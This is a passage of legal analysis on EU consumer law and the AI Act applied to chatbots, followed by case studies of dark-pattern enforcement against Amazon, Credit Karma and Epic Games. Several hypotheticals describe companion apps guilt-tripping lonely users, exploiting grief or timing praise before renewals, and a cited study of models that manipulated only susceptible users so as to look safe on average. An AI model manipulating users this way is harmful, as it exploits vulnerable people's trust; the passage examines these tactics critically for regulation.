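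The blog post *ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019) criticises the judgment as restrictive and complains that it does not explain how much pressure a consumer has to withstand. That complaint is fair, because the Court contrasts examples of aggressive conduct with a courier who merely waits, which leaves cases in between unclear, such as a courier who sighs and looks at his watch. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court again declined to treat a mild technique, the framing of loans and insurance as one package, as aggressive in all circumstances.

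### Consent by default

In November 2021 the AGCM fined Apple and Google €10 million each over the collection of users' data for commercial purposes. It found that each company had failed to inform users properly and had engaged in an aggressive practice. Google had preset users' consent to the commercial use of their data when they created an account. Apple, in the AGCM's view, gave users no real opportunity to choose in advance. In an article on the Apple case, Italia Oggi (2024) reported that the authority also objected to the complicated procedure for withdrawing consent.

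The AGCM's theory was that the design of each company's service conditioned users' choices by itself, without any employee pressuring them in person. An authority could use the same theory against almost any software, including a chatbot whose influence comes from its design rather than any single message.

Apple appealed, and the regional court annulled both of its fines. The AGCM then appealed to the Council of State, which in December 2024 restored the fine for inadequate information but not the one for pressuring users. Clifford Chance's *Italian competition newsletter* (2025) also lists the judgment as one about missing information.

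The Council of State did agree with the AGCM that handing over personal data to open an account is a commercial decision, even if the user buys nothing, because the data have economic value. In Italy, this brings many free chatbots within consumer law, and it supports the AGCM's argument in the DeepSeek case that choosing a free chatbot is a transactional decision.

The part of the case it lost suggests that it is hard to establish an aggressive practice from design alone, though one national judgment does not bind courts elsewhere. The SIM card fines also concerned a default setting, but the operators in that case had billed customers. The blacklist has an entry for that but none for a default that takes data.

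### Does a chatbot have power over its users?

The directive does not explain where a "position of power" must come from, and the CJEU has not explained it either. But the courier in Orange Polska had very little power in the ordinary sense. He had no authority over the customer and could not answer questions about the contract. The Court still accepted that a few remarks from a courier waiting for a signature could be undue influence.

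If that is enough to show power over a consumer, a chatbot's provider has a stronger case to answer. It may hold months of conversations in which a user has described his marriage, his debts and his moods. If the chatbot is a companion, the user may trust it as he would a friend. The chatbot also never tires, so it can respond to the twentieth refusal as patiently as to the first.

There is good support for treating superior knowledge as a form of power over consumers. In *Wind Tre*, the Court spoke of a "major imbalance of information and expertise" between mobile operators and their customers. Terryn and Martos Marquez, in *AI and Consumer Protection*, explain that companies can use consumers' data to predict their reactions and trigger desired behaviour, often without consumers realising that an offer has been tailored to them. They agree with other scholars that most, if not all, consumers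 are potentially vulnerable in digital markets because automated selling creates power imbalances. The European Commission accepted in its 2021 guidance on the directive that a trader who uses information about people's vulnerabilities may be exercising undue influence.

The argument from trust can draw on contract law. English courts have long set aside gifts and contracts made under the influence of a trusted adviser, such as a solicitor or religious leader, without requiring proof of a threat. The Max Planck Encyclopedia describes the rules on aggressive practices as closely related to such doctrines.

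In response, a company would point out that the directive requires pressure as well as power, whereas the English doctrine does not always require pressure. British consumer law, which derives from the directive, keeps the requirement. An official guide, *What businesses need to know about unfair commercial practices*, describes undue influence as putting pressure on consumers and limiting their chance to make an informed decision. The company could add that the Court always assumes an imbalance between traders and consumers. If exploiting superior knowledge were always undue influence, a salesman who used what he remembered about his customers would be breaking the law.

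The company's best authority is Orange Polska. The Court required an active application of pressure, and its examples describe a customer who feels uncomfortable. A user who receives a true argument tailored to him may feel comfortable. So may a user exposed to what Leiser (2024), in *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, calls the "darkest patterns", which operate in a service's underlying system, often through algorithms that personalise what each user sees, and may nudge people without their noticing. It is strange to say that someone was under pressure when neither he nor anyone watching would have noticed any.

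A court that did not count a waiting courier as pressure seems unlikely to accept that conditioning a person's will without his knowledge is an aggressive practice. The argument for accepting it is that discomfort was only an example, and that such conditioning takes away more freedom than a remark at the door. That is a reasonable view of freedom of choice, but it makes the word "pressure" almost redundant.

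Suppose a lonely man wants to cancel a €20 subscription to a companion app. The app replies, "You told me in March that nobody else listens to you. If you leave, I'll have no one either." This is very close to the courier's bad assessment, since the app claims that leaving would harm it and uses what the man has confided to make leaving more painful. Experiments on companion apps have found similar appeals when users say goodbye. If the app has millions of other users, a complaint could also allege a misleading practice, because the claim that it would have no one is false.

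Now suppose a second app has learned that this man responds to praise, and it praises him a little more in the week before his subscription renews. He renews happily. The provider has used the same power over him, perhaps more effectively, but it is hard to identify any pressure. An authority would probably do better with the UCPD's general clause, which does not require pressure. The AI Act's manipulation ban does not require pressure either, but a €20 renewal would not meet its harm condition.

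Article 8 can apply to a chatbot's conversation, but probably only where an authority can identify messages that make refusal difficult or unpleasant. The provider's knowledge and the user's trust help explain why those messages worked.

### The Article 9 factors in a conversation

The factors of timing and persistence apply readily to chatbots. A system that detects when a user is tired or upset can make its offer at that moment, and it can repeat an offer the user has already refused ten times. Who starts the conversation also matters. In Orange Polska, the Advocate General distinguished online shoppers, who choose to visit a website and can take their time, from people who receive a sales call, which may surprise them and leave them passive. A user who opens a shop's chatbot is like the online shopper, while someone who gets unprompted messages from an app at midnight is closer to the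 person who receives a sales call. The description of sales calls applies directly to AI voice agents that phone people to sell them something.

A chatbot's constant availability does not always make its persuasion more aggressive. Customers know that a courier has other deliveries to make, whereas a chatbot user can leave the contract open for an hour and ask twenty questions about it. The Advocate General's stricter standard for the trader's own staff would be reasonable for a shop's chatbot, which can usually answer questions about the terms. Location adds little to the assessment, because people carry their phones nearly everywhere.

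The rules against abusive language and unlawful threats need no adaptation for AI. An AI debt collector that threatens to publish people's names is doing what the Slovak court condemned, and consumers should have the same protection whether a person or a model wrote the message.

The factor of misfortune is harder to apply, although it seems well suited to chatbots, because people tell them about bereavements, divorces and illnesses that a shop assistant would rarely hear about. A model that steers a recently widowed woman towards an expensive subscription because she mentioned the funeral is exploiting a grave circumstance. Severe loneliness might also qualify, although it is not among the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act. But the factor applies only if the trader is aware of the misfortune. If the model has processed the conversation and no employee has read it, the company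 will argue that it was unaware.

This defence should not succeed where the company built the system to remember such details and use them in its sales messages. It is stronger where the model learned to do this in training and the company had no sign of it. Even then, the defence would remove only one of the factors in Article 9, and authorities could still find pressure in the persistence or wording of the messages. The misfortune factor does not cover most personalisation, however, because a weakness for praise or bargains is not a misfortune.

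Article 9's factor on non-contractual barriers to leaving applies most clearly when a chatbot handles cancellations. A customer faces such a barrier if she gets a new offer each time she asks to cancel or has to explain her reasons again after every answer, and the transcript will show how many times she asked.

A user who leaves a companion app may lose a companion that remembers years of his life, which can deter him more than a difficult cancellation form. But Article 9 concerns barriers that the trader imposes. If the loss only follows from the service ending, it is probably not such a barrier, just as a gym does not obstruct its members by having their friends there. The case for calling it a barrier is stronger if the provider could let users take their history with them but refuses, or if the companion brings up the loss whenever the user is close to cancelling.

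## Against whom is the effect measured: the average person, a vulnerable group or the individual user?

A companion app that pleads with its users not to leave will keep some of them and merely annoy others. An authority assessing whether the plea impairs freedom of choice must therefore decide whose freedom to consider. Under the UCPD, it is normally the average consumer's. The rules on misleading practices, aggressive practices and professional diligence all use this standard, which the Court of Justice developed in the 1990s, before the directive existed.

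### Ice cream, eggs and the average consumer

In the early 1990s Mars sold ice-cream bars across Europe that were 10% larger and had "+10%" marked on the wrapper. The coloured band around the mark covered considerably more than 10% of the wrapper. A German association against unfair competition went to court, arguing that many buyers would think the size of the band showed how much extra they were getting.

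The Court of Justice rejected this argument in one sentence in *Verein gegen Unwesen in Handel und Gewerbe Köln e.V. v Mars GmbH* (1995). It held that reasonably circumspect consumers know that the size of an advertising mark need not match the size of the increase it advertises. The Court cited no evidence of what shoppers thought. It was mainly concerned with trade, because the bars came from France, where the wrapper was lawful, and a German ban would have forced Mars to repackage them for one country.

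In another German case, an egg producer complained about a similar lack of evidence. Gut Springenheide sold its eggs as "six-grain" eggs, although the six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed, and a slip in each box praised the effect on quality. Food inspectors ordered the company to remove the description and the slip. An appeal court agreed, without hearing an expert, that they were likely to mislead a significant proportion of consumers. Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice whether judges had to find out what buyers actually expected, by survey if necessary, or could use a legal concept of the buyer.

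In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), the Court of Justice treated the average consumer as a legal standard. Judges must ask what an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" would presumably expect, and they can normally answer this without outside evidence. A judge who finds a case particularly difficult may commission a poll or an expert report as guidance. National law then determines what percentage of consumers must be misled to justify prohibiting the statement.

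Recital 18 of the UCPD adopts this formula, adds that courts should consider social, cultural and linguistic factors, and states that the test is not statistical. Judges therefore decide how the average consumer would react, and a practice can be unlawful even if 51% of people see through it.

Real people can also be less discerning than the law's average consumer. In *Can Bonus Packs Mislead Consumers?*, Purnhagen and van Herpen (2017) showed 126 students at a Dutch university one of four versions of a coffee pack with extra content. They then took the pack away and asked the students to mark on an outline how much of it was extra. Among the 29 students who had seen "+10%" in a band covering 28% of the pack, 82.8% marked too large an area, and about half marked more than twice the correct area. Even the students who remembered the 10% figure marked too much.

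The experiment makes the Court's confident claim about circumspect consumers look like a guess, but the Court would not necessarily have to decide Mars differently today. When asked for a percentage, students with the oversized band gave about the same answer as those with a correctly sized one. The experiment also did not test whether anyone would buy more coffee because of the band, and the UCPD requires a likely effect on a decision.

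Judges had reasons for accepting such guesses about the average consumer. A trader can apply a single standard, which assumes that consumers reason fairly well, without surveying shoppers in every member state, and a few gullible buyers cannot keep a harmless product off the market. But this standard gives less protection to real people who reason less well than it assumes.

### Loans, insurance and biased reasoning

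Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice to reconsider this trade-off in a case about Compass Banca. Between January 2015 and July 2018, the bank offered customers insurance at the same time as personal loans. The policies covered events such as illness, which were unrelated to the loan but could make it harder to repay. Customers could take the loan without the insurance, but they signed both contracts together, and the AGCM concluded that many saw them as one inseparable offer.

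The bank offered to let every customer cancel the insurance without affecting the loan. The AGCM also wanted seven days between the two signatures. Compass Banca refused, partly because its competitors faced no such rule. It proposed instead to contact customers after a week, ask whether they still wanted the insurance, and pay the premium for that week itself. In November 2019 the AGCM found that the bank had engaged in an aggressive practice and fined it €4.7 million. A regional court upheld the decision, and the bank appealed to the Council of State.

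The Council of State asked whether the concept of the average consumer should reflect research on "bounded rationality", the theory that people decide with limited information, attention and memory. On this theory, they react to how a trader frames an offer as well as to its content. The court also asked whether framing two products so that they seem inseparable is always an aggressive practice, and whether an authority may require a pause between the contracts.

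In November 2024, the Court of Justice's judgment in *Compass Banca SpA v Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* kept the established definition of the average consumer but made it more realistic. "Reasonably well-informed" refers to what any consumer can be expected to know, not to the details of the particular deal, which the trader has to supply. A consumer can also be "reasonably observant and circumspect" and still have cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment and choice.

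The Court added that the risk of a practice triggering a bias is not enough by itself. An authority must establish that, in the specific circumstances, the practice can materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. It can therefore rely on a bias only if reasonable people are prone to it.

The Court pointed out that the blacklist does not mention framing, so framing cannot be unfair in all circumstances. Offering a loan and insurance together without a pause involves no pressure in itself, even if the presentation creates a bias. The practice becomes aggressive only if the trader adds harassment, coercion or undue influence. It may still be misleading, because customers could have wrongly believed that they would not get the loan without the insurance. Compass Banca maintained that it had told them otherwise, and the Court left that question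 to the Italian judges.

The Court also ruled that an authority may not impose a waiting period, such as the seven-day pause, as a general precaution unless national law clearly provides for it. Once it has found that a particular trader acted unfairly, it may order one if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. The AGCM would have to explain why a call from the bank after a week was not enough. An authority that wanted a sales chatbot to wait a day before closing a deal would have to give a similar justification.

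### How far did the Court go?

The Advocate General in the case had gone further. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, he argued that the average consumer may in some situations be a person with bounded rationality, for example when people tend to buy a product compulsively or under emotional stress. He thought the word "reasonably" in "reasonably observant" excluded only people so careless or naive that protecting them would be disproportionate, and did not require consumers to be perfectly observant.

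He also gave framing a larger role in aggressive practices. In his view, a trader could exert undue influence partly through how it presented an offer, and authorities should give this particular weight when customers were under economic pressure. He agreed with the Italian judges that the borrowers' need for money, the complicated contracts, the combined offer and the short time to decide were all relevant. He thought that even mentioning a possible illness to a borrower might count as exploiting a misfortune. The Court mentioned the same circumstances only when it discussed whether the bank had misled its customers.

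If the Court had followed Emiliou, an authority could have assumed that people in a certain situation, such as users who turn to a chatbot in distress, reason poorly. Under the judgment, the authority has to establish the effect of the practice in each case.

Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the ruling a cautious update. In their view, its explicit recognition of cognitive biases is new, but the threshold for relying on them is high, and they expect national courts to reach different results. The blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) also describes the threshold as high, but argues that more behavioural research would not settle the matter, because judges who define the average consumer are really deciding how much protection people deserve.

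Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, welcomes the Court's openness to cognitive biases but criticises it for referring to limits on decision-making without explaining what they are. This is a serious gap for cases about AI. The Court gave cognitive biases as one example of these limits. Tiredness, grief or emotional dependence on a chatbot could be others, but an authority cannot be sure that a court would accept them.

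### Targeted groups and vulnerable groups

The UCPD uses a benchmark other than the general average consumer in two situations. The first is when a trader directs a practice at a particular group. Authorities then consider its effect on the average member of that group, so they would judge an advertisement for debt relief by its effect on people in debt. This does not always help consumers. Keen amateur photographers know more about cameras than the general public, so a vague claim in a photography magazine may be less likely to mislead its readers.

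The other exception protects vulnerable people whom the trader may not have targeted. Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) applies where a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and where the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. Authorities then assess the practice by its effect on the average member of that group, so someone who is unusually susceptible even within it may still lack protection. The provision does not affect ordinary exaggeration in advertising.

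These conditions fit some consumers much better than others. Children are easy to identify, and a toy company can foresee how they will react, but someone whose judgement is poor for a month after a divorce belongs to no obvious group. Recital 19 introduces the characteristics with "such as", which suggests that the list is open. The European Commission also accepted in its 2021 guidance that vulnerability can depend on a person's situation.

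In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 expressly recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) gives mourning, divorce and the loss of a job as examples. This wording would make it easier to protect a recently widowed woman whom a chatbot steers towards an expensive subscription.

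AI may make credulity more important as a ground of vulnerability. This ground is of little use against a newspaper advertisement, because nobody knows which readers are credulous. But a system that records which users believe its claims, and makes bolder claims to them, has in effect identified the group. Its provider would find it hard to argue that the group was not identifiable, although it might still argue that it could not have foreseen what the system would do.

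### Is everyone vulnerable online?

Natali Helberger and other legal scholars argue in *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (2021), a study for BEUC, the umbrella body of European consumer organisations, that it is a mistake to confine vulnerability to special groups because digital markets make everyone potentially vulnerable. A company that observes its customers and can tailor its interface to each of them can find a moment of weakness in anyone, or create one. A careful and well-educated buyer may be an easy target at midnight after a bad day. On this view, vulnerability results from the relationship between the company and the customer rather than from a defect in the customer.

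*The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* (Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, 2021) likewise describes several ways personalisation can exploit people's characteristics and external circumstances. BEUC has taken this argument to the EU, asking it in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) to redefine the average consumer so that the term reflects all consumers' potential vulnerability online.

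One objection concerns legal certainty. A trader can judge in advance how a reasonably attentive person will understand an advertisement, but not what might exploit each customer when they are most vulnerable. And if everyone counts as vulnerable, an authority can no longer use the term to decide whom to protect more strictly. Uncertainty can also weaken enforcement. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation on Digital Fairness* notes that unclear law deters people from suing, because they may have to pay the other side's costs. However, the Institute was criticising the existing rules on dark patterns, so its point supports clearer rules, but not necessarily the average-person standard.

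The objection is also weaker against companies that personalise, because they can hardly claim that they had no means of knowing their customers. A supermarket that prints a leaflet knows little about its readers, but the provider of a companion app may know when a user sleeps, what he fears and which messages brought him back last time.

Critics also worry about paternalism, and Hinrichs and De Hert themselves describe a broader notion of the vulnerable consumer as more paternalistic. If the law presumes that adults are easily led, authorities may forbid offers that most people understand and want. Supporters can reply, mostly correctly, that a ban on exploiting weaknesses removes a sales technique and leaves the product available. But a provider that fears liability might go further than the law requires and, for example, stop its chatbot from discussing money with anyone who seems upset,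 including people who need advice about their debts.

Helberger and her colleagues are probably right that anyone can be vulnerable to a system that knows enough about them, but an authority still has to prove that a particular system used a particular weakness. Emiliou's approach would have achieved much of what they want without declaring everyone vulnerable, because the average consumer, as he understands the term, can be under stress.

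### Choosing a yardstick for AI that adapts to one person

The AI Act's manipulation ban protects "a person or a group of persons". Read literally, this means the effect is measured against the actual user. The legislators knew the average-consumer standard from the UCPD and left it out.

But an authority cannot always measure the effect on an actual user. The Commission's guidelines allow it to act before a system has distorted anyone's behaviour, and it must then consider the effect on a hypothetical person. Because the guidelines draw on consumer law, the average consumer is a natural starting point. However, they also give messages tailored to a user's personal data as an example of a manipulative technique, and it would make little sense to judge such messages by their effect on people they were not written for.

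The table applies the three plausible benchmarks to three examples. It covers only distortion, not the AI Act's requirement of significant harm.

| Conduct | Average person | Average member of the group the system selected | Actual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot gives every customer the same false deadline | Distortion likely | Same result, since the system selected nobody | Depends on whether this customer believed it |
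| A model encourages drug use, but only in users who mention an addiction | Distortion unlikely | Distortion likely | Distortion if the advice changed what the user did |
| An app praises one man more before his renewal date because praise has worked on him | Distortion unlikely | Unclear, because there is no obvious group | Possible, but hard to prove |

The average person is a good standard for a system that treats everyone alike. A provider can apply it before release, and an authority can apply it without knowing anything about individual users. The standard works badly for a system that adapts to its users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models that manipulated only the susceptible 2% of simulated users, and these models would look safe if measured by their effect on the average user.

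Measuring the effect against the average member of the selected group solves this problem, and this benchmark has a basis in the UCPD's rule on targeted groups. The provider need not have chosen the group directly. If its system treats users differently based on what they reveal, the system has selected a group, and an authority can ask how a typical person who revealed the same things would react.

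However, the authority must not define the group as everyone who gave in to the manipulation, because its average member would then give in by definition. It should instead define the group by what the system responded to, such as a mention of addiction or a recent bereavement. Sometimes this will be impossible, because a large model may react to subtle cues in how people write, and the users it selects may have nothing in common that an investigator could name.

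Measuring the effect against the individual user fits the AI Act's wording best. The Commission's 2021 guidance on consumer law gives this standard some support. As the law firm Wiggin (2022) reports, the guidance warns that traders can use data and constant testing to develop "personalised persuasion practices". For highly personalised practices, the Commission accepts the perspective of the single person who was exposed to them. Like the AI Act guidelines, the 2021 guidance does not bind courts, and this position is hard to reconcile with case law that has always treated the average consumer as an objective standard. The UPC judgment is no precedent for an individual standard, because it addressed whether misleading one consumer is enough, not how susceptible that consumer may be.

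A standard based only on the individual user would also be unfair to some providers. One user in a million may read a harmless joke as an instruction, which even a careful provider could not have foreseen. It is hard to prove what one person would otherwise have decided, especially if that person now regrets the decision and wants a refund.

It is probably best to measure the effect against a reasonable person in the user's position. The authority would imagine someone reasonably observant and circumspect, but with the user's characteristics and circumstances that the system had information about, such as grief, debts or a weakness for praise. A provider would not be responsible for a peculiarity that its system could not have detected. If the system detected and used a peculiarity, the provider could not argue in its defence that other people would have resisted.

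Compass Banca leaves some room for measuring the effect against the individual user, since the Court told judges to consider the specific circumstances and mentioned the borrowers' need for money. But extending the judgment to a personal weakness for praise would stretch it, because the Court still asks how a reasonably circumspect person would react. That step would have to be justified by the AI Act's own wording. Recital 29 would still protect providers where the effect results from factors beyond their control.

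Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act avoids part of this difficulty by naming the characteristics that matter, such as age. An authority that brings a case about older users does not have to argue that younger users would also have been deceived. If a user is instead vulnerable because of loneliness or a susceptibility to praise, the outcome may depend on whether the effect under Article 5(1)(a) is measured against the average person, a vulnerable group or that user.

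## What evidence won the cases against dark patterns?

Whichever standard a court adopts, the authority still has to prove what a system did and how it was likely to affect people. Consumer authorities have often had to do this in cases about dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Their evidence has ranged from screenshots to executives' memos and companies' own experiments. The biggest American cases ended in settlements, so judges have weighed less of this evidence than you might expect from the size of the payments.

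### Amazon's checkout pages and internal memos

In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for delivery benefits and discounts. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that Amazon had used dark patterns to enrol millions of people who had not knowingly agreed, and had made Prime hard to leave. The main statute was the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which covers online subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. ROSCA requires sellers to clearly disclose all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information, obtain express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

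Many customers saw the Prime offer while buying something else. On one version of the page, an orange button read "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery". Clicking it enrolled customers in Prime, even if they then abandoned the purchase. To continue without enrolling, customers had to click a link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". Members could cancel through an online process that Amazon called Iliad, which required them to confirm their decision on three successive pages.

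In *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), Judge John Chun of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled on both sides' requests for judgment without a trial. An American judge grants this only on points where no reasonable jury could disagree, so the ruling separates evidence that settled a point from good evidence that was still open to dispute.

The FTC won one point about Amazon's conduct outright using only pictures of the pages, without having to show that any customer was confused. ROSCA requires a company to disclose its terms before it collects billing information, and the pictures showed that Amazon collected customers' billing information on one page and disclosed Prime's terms on the next. Amazon argued that customers agreed to the use of their stored details when they saw the terms, and it cited an expert on where the terms appeared. The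 judge replied that disclosure still had to come first and that the expert had not addressed the order.

The FTC had far more evidence on the other three questions, which the judge left to the jury: whether the disclosures were clear, whether customers gave informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple. It had a consumer survey, Amazon's own surveys of departing members, and records of what people did in Iliad, the Prime cancellation process. Many people who started to cancel but did not finish used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days and had not clicked a button to keep their membership, which suggests that they gave up rather than changed their minds.

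Amazon responded with its own studies and experts, which found that customers recognise such buttons and can complete the cancellation process. It also criticised the method of the FTC's survey. The judge held that a jury may consider a survey despite such criticisms, which affect only how much weight it deserves. A reasonable jury could have believed either side.

Amazon's internal documents attracted the most attention. Employees had written that "customers sign up without knowing they did" and described unwanted enrolment as "an unspoken cancer". Project Iliad's stated goal was to help Amazon retain more members who tried to cancel. But other employees testified that few people enrolled by accident, and a manager's worry about confused customers does not show how many there were.

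The documents were decisive on a different question, whether two executives responsible for Prime, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, were personally liable. Both had received a comprehensive memo on the problems with enrolment and cancellation, and Lindsay knew that changes to the enrolment button had reduced unwanted sign-ups. The FTC had to show that they controlled the practices and either knew of the deception or were recklessly indifferent to it. It did not have to show that they intended to defraud anyone. Judge Chun ruled that they were personally liable for any violations the FTC established against Amazon. He gave no weight to their later testimony that they had not meant to break the law, because nothing in the record supported it. He left the case against a third executive, who was less involved in running Prime, to the jury.

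The trial opened on 22 September 2025 and the parties settled on its fourth day. According to *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion to customers. The FTC estimated that 35 million people were affected. Amazon must now show a clear button for declining Prime and let customers cancel by the same method they used to join.

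Amazon insisted that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). No court decided whether Iliad was too complicated. One trial judge did find a violation over billing information, but that ruling does not bind other courts.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, points out in *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025) that it and its partners had highlighted these practices more than four years earlier. The pages were open to anyone, but it took an investigation to uncover the memos.

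### Credit Karma's A/B tests

Credit Karma lets members monitor their credit scores and advertises other companies' credit cards to them. The FTC (2022) accused it of telling many members, between February 2018 and April 2021, that they were "pre-approved" for a card when they were not. For many of these offers, the card companies rejected almost a third of the people who applied. Applying also led to a credit check, which lowered many applicants' scores.

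The FTC's *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022) sets out evidence that Credit Karma falsely told users they were "pre-approved" for card offers, and that the claim influenced them. Rejection rates proved that the claim was false, and one card company confirmed that it did not preapprove anyone for offers on Credit Karma. In Credit Karma's A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to two versions of a product, "pre-approved" attracted more clicks than a message that users had "excellent" odds. An internal document attributed this to the certainty the claim gave people. Credit Karma's training materials also told customer service staff to expect questions from baffled applicants who had been "pre-approved" and then refused.

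An A/B test that assigns users at random is about the best evidence of influence there is, because the two groups should differ only in what they saw. A European authority could use such a test in the same way. Clicking through to an offer would probably count as a transactional decision under the UCPD, as entering a shop does.

Such a test does not prove deception, because an honest and attractive offer also gets more clicks than a dull one. The FTC could rely on the result because it had separate proof that the claim was false. If a company told no lies but made its offer at the most effective moment, the same kind of test would show only that the timing works, and the authority would still have to prove that the technique was manipulative.

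Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million to settle the case, so no judge assessed the tests. The FTC (2023) issued its final complaint in January 2023, and its order requires the company to keep records of future user research, including A/B tests, surveys, eye-tracking studies and recordings of people's sessions. Those records should give the FTC evidence if it has to act against the company again.

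### Fortnite in the United States

Epic Games makes Fortnite, a free online game in which players pay for costumes and dance moves. In December 2022 it agreed to pay $245 million to settle the FTC's allegation that dark patterns had led players into unwanted purchases. Because of a confusing button layout, a player trying to wake the game from sleep mode or preview an item could buy something with one press. Until 2018, children could also buy the game's currency without a parent's consent.

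The FTC's evidence against Epic was mostly about what the company had been told. The FTC alleged that Epic ignored more than one million complaints and repeated warnings from employees that "huge" numbers of users were being wrongly charged. It also alleged that Epic used internal testing to make the cancel and refund features harder to find. If so, Epic would have measured how easily customers could find these features and then chosen a design that worked less well for them.

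A million complaints are strong evidence that a problem was widespread and that the company knew about it, though they cannot show what share of players was confused, because the people who complain are not a random sample. The complaints were especially persuasive here because an unwanted charge is easy to notice on a bank statement. The FTC later made the order final, again without a court ruling on the evidence.

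### Fortnite in the Netherlands

The Dutch case is more useful for the UCPD because it applied that directive and a court reviewed the result. *Decision of the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets* (2023) imposed fines totalling €1,125,000 on Epic over the treatment of children in Fortnite's Item Shop and advertisements.

Some items in the shop appeared next to a timer that counted down from 24 hours. Between February and December 2021, ACM officials recorded the offers on several consecutive days in almost every month. Half of the 60 sets of items they recorded stayed on sale for longer than 24 hours. The officials could establish exactly how long 14 of the sets were on sale, and the average was 15 days. Epic's licensing contracts also provided for the sets to be on sale for several days. Epic said its website explained the timers, but the ACM found the explanation too far from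 the shop to help a child who was deciding whether to buy.

The UCPD blacklists false time limits, so this evidence was enough to prove the case. The ACM took much the same approach to advertisements that directly urged children to buy, which the UCPD also blacklists. It had dated images of three kinds of message.

The ACM had to prove more for its third charge, that the design of the shop as a whole breached professional diligence by rushing children into decisions about an unclear offer. It first had to show that the shop should be judged by its effect on children. It cited the cartoon style, the game's 12+ age rating, parental controls, licensed Hasbro toys, and a survey in which 27% of Dutch children had played the game in 2021. Epic said it aimed at other age groups but offered no support for this.

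The ACM then cited about a dozen studies on scarcity, impulse buying and children's self-control. Epic's expert found faults in most of them. Several showed only correlations. One was a student thesis that analysed online comments, one was an unreviewed working paper, and one had appeared in a journal for readers aged 8 to 15. The ACM conceded many of these points but argued that the studies supported one another. It did not run an experiment in the game, and its decision did not draw on any experiment by Epic.

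On 14 January 2026 the District Court of Rotterdam upheld the ACM's decision. The blog post *Dutch court upholds Fortnite fine for UCPD violations* (2026) reports that Epic had objected that there was no proof its design actually influenced children. The court answered that the ACM only had to make such an effect sufficiently plausible. The court cited, among other things, research finding that 37% of children who played this version of Fortnite bought things in the game, and that many of the buyers later regretted it.

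This is fairly weak evidence of cause, since children also regret things they buy without a timer. It was enough because the UCPD covers practices that are only likely to distort decisions. According to the ACM's *Ruling of the District Court of Rotterdam* (2026), Epic no longer contested the misleading timers or the amount of the fines, so the court did not have to test the officials' recordings. Epic could still appeal to a higher court.

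### What European authorities saw from outside

Other European cases also began with what a customer could see. In March 2024 the Polish consumer authority, UOKiK, fined Amazon about 31 million złoty (roughly €7 million). Amazon's Polish site presented goods as available, promised delivery dates and showed a clock counting down to the order deadline. But under its terms, a contract existed only once Amazon dispatched the goods, so it could still cancel an order that a customer thought was settled. A customer could see much of the contradiction by comparing the product page with the terms.

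In an EU-wide check published in January 2023, the European Commission and national authorities searched 399 online shops for three kinds of dark pattern. They found at least one in 148 shops, including fake countdown timers in 42. Such a check is an easy way to find suspects, but it does not establish that any particular shop broke the law, so national authorities still had to take up individual cases.

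In April 2025 the British consumer authority, the CMA, gained the power to fine companies for breaking consumer law without first going to court. It opened its first eight cases under that power in November 2025, against firms including the ticket sites StubHub and viagogo. The cases concerned fees that appeared late in a purchase, preselected optional extras and misleading time-limited offers. An official can record all of these by going through the checkout as a customer.

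The Commission's December 2025 decision against X, formerly Twitter, was its first on deceptive design under the Digital Services Act. X had started selling its blue "verified" badge to anyone, without meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The Commission concluded that the badge deceived users about whom they were dealing with. The main evidence was X's own subscription offer. The €120 million fine also covered X's advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers access to data. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

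The Commission looked further beyond the interface in its cases against Meta and TikTok. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in the process for reporting illegal content. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. Neither finding is final, and the companies may respond. In the TikTok case the Commission relied on internal data, the company's own risk assessments, scientific research and interviews with experts on addiction. It also criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, a criticism that screenshots of the feed could not have supported.

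### Which evidence carried weight

The table compares the types of evidence by what they established and whether a judge tested them.

| Evidence | What it was best at proving | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and dated recordings | What customers saw and in what order | Won the billing point against Amazon without a trial; Epic dropped its challenge on the Dutch timers |
| Internal documents | What the company knew and wanted | Decisive against two Amazon executives; otherwise left to the jury |
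| The company's experiments | That a particular design changed behaviour | Credit Karma settled, so no judge assessed them |
| Complaints | That a problem was widespread and the company knew | Epic settled in the United States |
| Surveys, studies and experts | That people were confused or susceptible | Conflicting in the Amazon case; enough in Rotterdam |

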